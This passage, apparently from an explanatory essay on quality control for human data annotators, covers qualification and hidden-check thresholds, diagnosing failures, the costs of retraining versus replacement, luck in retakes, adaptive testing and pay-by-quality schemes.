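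Xu and colleagues don't report how many batches they reassigned or how large the batches were. If a batch had 50 items, they would have inspected ten and tolerated one mistake, so a batch with ten wrong answers would have passed about 35 per cent of the time. Reassignment also requires a spare annotator. Three annotators judged every comparison, so giving one annotator's batch to either of the others would have counted that person's opinion twice.

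In the Bangladeshi project, all 14 candidates passed, with kappas from 0.66 to 0.81. If they shared the work equally, each met about 570 hidden checks over eight months, enough to judge one person. But the project used the same threshold for admitting people and for pausing them, so someone who started at 0.66 could fall below it by chance, even if their work hadn't got worse. A slightly lower threshold for pausing would prevent that.

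Alim and colleagues don't say how many annotators they paused or how those annotators did after retraining. They report a kappa of 0.73 for the finished work, but they also report that the two annotators of each comment chose the same label 78.4 per cent of the time. With this dataset's mix of labels, that rate of agreement implies a kappa of only about 0.66.

### Finding the cause first

A failing score doesn't show why the annotator failed. A hypothetical test has 20 faulty summaries, with five errors of each type, and a pass mark of 80 per cent.

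| Errors missed, of 5 | Gita | Hugo | Ines | Jon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong name | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Invented detail | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Rounded number | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Score, of 20 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 15 |

All four people fail, and they all missed most of the rounded numbers. When many people miss the same item or type of item, the designer should suspect the answer key or the guidelines before using the totals to retrain or replace everybody. Perhaps the guidelines never mentioned rounding. Without the five rounded-number items, Gita and Jon each score 14 of 15 and pass. If the guidelines did cover rounding clearly, everyone needs the same short lesson.

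Hugo still fails, with 11 of 15, but he caught every wrong date and name. He may be comparing the facts in the summary with the article without checking whether each one appears there at all. A few worked examples might fix that, and the experiments on training suggest that reading good solutions can work better than more practice. The pattern would be much weaker evidence if the test had only one or two invented details, since anyone can miss one.

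Ines missed errors of every type, so the likely causes are ability or effort. Working time can help to tell these apart. Rashkin and colleagues checked each annotator's median time per story, variation in that time, and agreement with others. They graded outliers' work by hand before deciding whether to remove anyone. That was wise because people barely agreed (an alpha of 0.15) on whether a story was already good enough, so removing people for disagreement alone would have punished them for their opinions.

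Very fast answers are stronger evidence of carelessness than unusual ones. One 2010 project dismissed workers who answered three or more questions in less than three seconds each, which is hardly enough time to read a sentence. Smaller differences in speed are weak evidence, and at WMT25 speed didn't predict agreement at all.

The project can also give Ines a short test and tell her that it counts. If she does well, she can do the work but probably hasn't been trying, so a bonus might help but another lesson won't. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues ran randomized experiments on Mechanical Turk and found tasks on which bonuses for good work improved quality. On those tasks, the exact standard for earning the bonus didn't matter much. If Ines fails even when she knows the test counts, she may need longer training or a different kind of work.

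### When retraining is cheaper

Suppose that retraining costs $R$ and works with probability $s$, and that hiring a qualified replacement costs $H$. Replacing the annotator immediately costs $H$. Retraining her first costs $R$, plus $H$ if it doesn't work, for an average of $R + (1-s)H$. Retraining is therefore cheaper if

$$R < sH$$

Zhang and colleagues paid $42.80 for each qualified summary rater. At that price, retraining that works half the time is worth up to $21.40. If a trainer earning $30 an hour spends 20 minutes on it, and the annotator gets $3.75 for half an hour, retraining costs $13.75 and has to work at least 32 per cent of the time to be worth trying before replacing the annotator.

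Replacing an annotator often costs more. With people paid the federal minimum wage to take the test, a replacement cost about $104, and retraining would have to work only 13 per cent of the time to break even. Neither figure includes the researchers' time or the delay while they look for someone. But a project with a waiting list of people who have already passed can replace an annotator for almost nothing.

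The rule assumes that the retrained annotator will be as good as a replacement. If she is worse, her extra mistakes add a cost $L$, and the condition becomes $R < s(H-L)$. Suppose she will do another 1,000 items and make 20 more mistakes than a replacement would, each costing $1 to fix. With a 50 per cent chance of success, retraining is then worth $11.40, less than the $13.75 it costs. If she knows the project well and will make fewer mistakes than a newcomer, $L$ is negative and the case for retraining is stronger.

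It also assumes that a retest will catch her if she hasn't improved. If she would pass anyway with probability $f$, and keeping her would then cost the project $D$, retraining pays when

$$R < sH - (1-s)\,f\,(D-H)$$

Suppose keeping a weak annotator would lead to 200 extra errors at 50 cents each, so $D$ is $100. An annotator who is right 70 per cent of the time has a 38 per cent chance of passing a retest that requires 8 correct answers out of 10. With that retest, retraining is worth only about $10.50. If the retest instead requires 21 out of 25, her chance of passing falls to 9 per cent and retraining is worth almost $19. In this example, whether to retrain at all depends on the length of the retest.

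Few projects know $s$, because they don't track how many retrained annotators later do good work. A project can start with a guess and update it after every case. It should judge success by the annotator's later work rather than by the retest, since people can pass without having improved.

### Retakes and luck

Every extra attempt gives a weak annotator another chance to pass by luck. The table shows how often people would pass an 8-of-10 test if they learned nothing between attempts and got new questions each time.

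| Right on average | Passes on the first try | Passes at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 16% |
| 60% | 17% | 42% |
| 70% | 38% | 76% |
| 80% | 68% | 97% |
| 90% | 93% | Almost 100% |

Most annotators who usually get 70 per cent of answers right would fail the test on a single try, but three-quarters of them would pass if allowed three. With unlimited tries, even someone guessing at yes-or-no questions would more likely than not pass by the 13th.

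If an annotator has had no training between attempts, adding up the scores largely solves the problem of weak annotators passing by luck. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time has only a 16 per cent chance of getting at least 24 of 30 questions right, compared with 97 per cent for someone who is right 90 per cent of the time. After real training, the old score may no longer reflect the annotator's ability, so a longer retest is fairer than counting the first result against her.

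Luck also makes retraining look better than it is. Suppose that 100 annotators each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly and take the 8-of-10 test. About 32 will fail, with an average score of 6.5. If those 32 take another test the next day without any training, their average will be about 8, and about 22 of them will pass. A project that had given them a lesson before the second test would probably conclude that the lesson had worked for two-thirds of them.

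Some people who fail a test were unlucky that day, and they will usually score higher the next time even without a lesson. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. As with the stopped exam markers, the project needs a comparison group that gets no lesson to measure how much the lesson helped. If that group does just as well, a second test is enough, and it is cheaper than training.

Retests need fresh questions, particularly if annotators saw the answers after the first attempt. An annotator who normally gets 70 per cent of questions right has a 38 per cent chance of scoring at least eight out of ten. If she remembers the answers to five repeated questions, she needs only three of the other five, and her chance of passing rises to 84 per cent. A project that allows two attempts therefore needs at least twice as many test questions, which is a good reason to limit attempts. The International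 Baccalaureate and ETS both allow only two attempts.

The unlimited retakes in the clicking project were less risky than they sound, because all 20 clicks had to be right. Someone who places 70 per cent of her clicks correctly would almost never pass, however often she tried. Forbidding retakes would have turned away many good workers, since even someone who places 97 per cent correctly would have a nearly 50 per cent chance of failing the first try. But the test used a small pool of images, so some people may have learned where to click on those objects.

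### Deciding after every answer

All these rules fix the number of questions in advance. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) instead describes a program that decides after each answer whether to give a worker another test question, give her real work, or replace her.

One criticism of fixed rules is that people choose the numbers mostly by instinct. Three projects had workers label relationships between things named in a text. The first used 13 per cent test questions and dismissed workers below 67 per cent accuracy, the second used 20 per cent and a cutoff of 80 per cent, and the third used 30 per cent and a cutoff of 85 per cent. None explained how to calculate these settings.

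The program uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning when important facts are hidden. The model treats each worker as either skilled or unskilled, and either trying or guessing. Because these facts are hidden, the program keeps a probability for each possibility and updates it after every test question. It also allows for the chance that a worker will leave or stop trying after any question.

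A correct label on real work earns the program 1 point. For a wrong one, the program scores

$$\frac{a^*}{a^*-1}$$

points, a negative number, where $a^*$ is the lowest accuracy the client will accept. If that is 75 per cent, a wrong label costs 3 points, so a worker who is right exactly 75 per cent of the time earns nothing on average.

Suppose that half of all workers are skilled and right 90 per cent of the time, and the rest are right 60 per cent of the time. If we ignore the possibility that a worker stops trying, the program would work as follows.

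| Test answers so far | Chance that she is skilled | Expected accuracy | Expected points per real label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 0 |
| One right | 60% | 78% | +0.12 |
| One wrong | 20% | 66% | −0.36 |
| One wrong, then four right | 56% | 77% | +0.07 |
| Four right | 84% | 85% | +0.40 |

After a worker gets one test question wrong, giving her real work would lose points, but she may still be skilled. The program has to decide whether finding out is worth more test questions. In simulations, it tested new workers for a while and then made about one question in six a test question. If a worker got one of these wrong, it gave her more.

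Bragg and colleagues also ran the program on recorded answers from Mechanical Turk, where workers had matched names in sentences to Wikipedia articles. The target was 85 per cent accuracy. They compared the program with using no tests and with a fixed rule under which workers answered seven test questions at the start and were dismissed if they made more than one mistake.

| Dataset | No tests | Seven tests at the start | Adaptive program |
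|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | 3,857 labels, 79.8% right | 2,895 labels, 87.5% right | 2,656 labels, 90.8% right |
| Rajpal | 8,885 labels, 84.9% right | 7,629 labels, 86.8% right | 6,867 labels, 87.7% right |
| LinTag | 3,999 labels, 76.3% right | 2,842 labels, 78.4% right | 1,253 labels, 79.6% right |

On LinWiki, the program scored 111 per cent more points than the fixed rule. That figure depends heavily on the penalty, because with a target of 85 per cent each wrong label cancels almost six right ones. Calculations from the published figures show that the program produced about 120 fewer wrong labels than the fixed rule and about 120 fewer right ones. This is worthwhile if mistakes do serious harm, but a client who gave right and wrong labels equal weight would gain nothing.

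The gains were smaller on Rajpal, where weak workers tended to leave after a few questions anyway. On LinTag, too few workers were good enough, and no policy reached the target. A project in that position needs to recruit elsewhere or make the task easier.

Dismissing a worker was cheaper in the experiment than it would be in real hiring. The program was charged for questions but not for recruitment, so replacing someone cost only the questions needed to test the next person. With a recruitment cost of $42.80, it should dismiss workers less readily. The researchers also reused workers from the recordings when they ran out, and shuffled each worker's answers, so these tests couldn't show how well the program detects a real decline.

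The program can't choose to teach an annotator either. Bragg and colleagues suggest a version that could, which would let it weigh retraining against replacement in the same calculation. Until somebody builds a version that suits its work, a small team can apply the main idea by giving an annotator who misses a check more checks before deciding what to do.

### Paying by quality instead

In *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, a talk about work at New York University, Panos Ipeirotis objects to using any cutoff. He argues that good workers have no reason to do better than the cutoff requires, and that decent workers who fall just below it lose their jobs even though their labels are useful.

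Accuracy can also be a bad basis for a cutoff. In one job, people rated websites for an advertising company, AdSafe, from G (suitable for everyone) through P and R to X (pornography). About 85 per cent of the sites were G and 5 per cent were in each of the other categories. A spammer who rated everything G would be wrong only 15 per cent of the time. AdSafe's chief executive, who was strict, would be wrong 73 per cent of the time, because he rated 80 per cent of the G sites P and all of the P sites R.

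His ratings were nevertheless far more useful than the spammer's, which contained no information about the sites. When he chose G or P, the site was always G, and when he chose X, it was always X. Only his R ratings were ambiguous, since half of those sites were really P. Software that corrects for these habits can reduce his error rate to 5 per cent.

Ipeirotis therefore scores workers after correcting for such habits:

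$$\text{quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{expected cost of errors in the worker's corrected labels}}{\text{expected cost of errors in a spammer's labels}}$$

On this measure, a spammer scores 0 and a perfect worker scores 1. With these proportions of sites, the chief executive scores about 0.81.

Workers who meet the client's standard receive the full price. The others are paid less, depending on how many workers like them the client would need to reach the same standard. Suppose the standard is about 90 per cent accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Three workers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, and make independent mistakes, will reach 89.6 per cent by majority vote. Each would receive roughly a third of the full price instead of being dismissed.

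This makes good use of imperfect work, but it moves much of the risk to the workers. Those paid a third of the price may be working just as long and as hard, and on a platform with a median wage of $2.54 an hour, their pay would be miserable. Luck also affects pay when the score depends on a few checks. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time will get at least nine out of ten checks right 38 per cent of the time. Paying everyone a fair base rate plus a bonus for quality would keep the incentive without such low wages. A project could also keep the annotator at full pay and have other people label the same items.

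Correcting an annotator's labels for her habits requires enough known answers or overlapping work to learn those habits, so it works better for someone who has labeled hundreds of items than for a candidate who has just failed a short test. If an annotator is strict but consistent, explaining where the boundary lies may be easier than continuing to correct her labels.

Ipeirotis also reports that some workers were furious about their quality scores, while one with 92 per cent wanted to know what she was doing wrong. In another experiment, his team punished bad answers with delays and fake loading errors, and rewarded good ones with faster and more varied work. Most spammers left quickly, but 15 per cent began to do good work. So some people who seem hopeless can do the job when careless work no longer benefits them. But an honest worker whom the system wrongly suspected would see only what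 looked like a broken website, and would have no decision to appeal.

### Work already submitted

When an annotator fails a check, the project also has to decide what to do with her earlier labels. The Bangladeshi project reviewed the affected batches, while Rashkin and colleagues removed the failing annotators' work. The clicking project largely avoided the problem because nobody could submit a batch of ten images without passing the check inside it.

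How far back to go through a failed annotator's labels depends on when the problem started. If she did well on hidden checks for three months and then got worse, her early work is probably fine. If her results were always mediocre, she should never have passed the qualification test, and all her work is doubtful. A run of five passed checks is a safer place to stop than a single pass, because someone who is right 70 per cent of the time passes one check 70 per cent of the time but five in a row only 17 per cent of the time. With checks on 2 per cent of items, five checks span about 250 labels.

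Reviewing old labels can take as much work as making new ones. Wang and Ipeirotis (2013) raise this problem for crowd work in general in *A Framework for Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing*. A reviewer who has to read the whole article to check whether a summary is accurate might as well judge it without seeing the first annotator's verdict.

A failing annotator's old labels can still be useful. Suppose the annotator was right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no items, and a better one, who is right 90 per cent of the time, labels them again. Throwing away the first set leaves about ten errors. If the project keeps both sets, and the two people's mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 74 items, and 72 of those answers will be right. A senior reviewer who is right 95 per cent of the time can then settle the other 26, which leaves between three and four errors in total. Keeping the first set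 wouldn't help if the failing annotator had clicked at random, because a matching label from her wouldn't make an answer more likely to be right.

As with the rules for removing annotators, the project should decide which labels to delete before it sees how the deletions change the results. It should store the annotator's identity and the time with every label, or it won't be able to find the doubtful ones later. If the project has already used doubtful labels to compare AI systems, it can repeat the comparison without them and publish both results. If it has trained a model on them, it may have to retrain it.

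A project that discards an annotator's labels still has to decide whether to pay for them. An annotator who tried and failed still worked the hours, and the project chose the test that admitted her. Graham and colleagues usually paid in such cases. The cost of a lenient pass mark therefore includes paying for the discarded labels as well as having the work redone.
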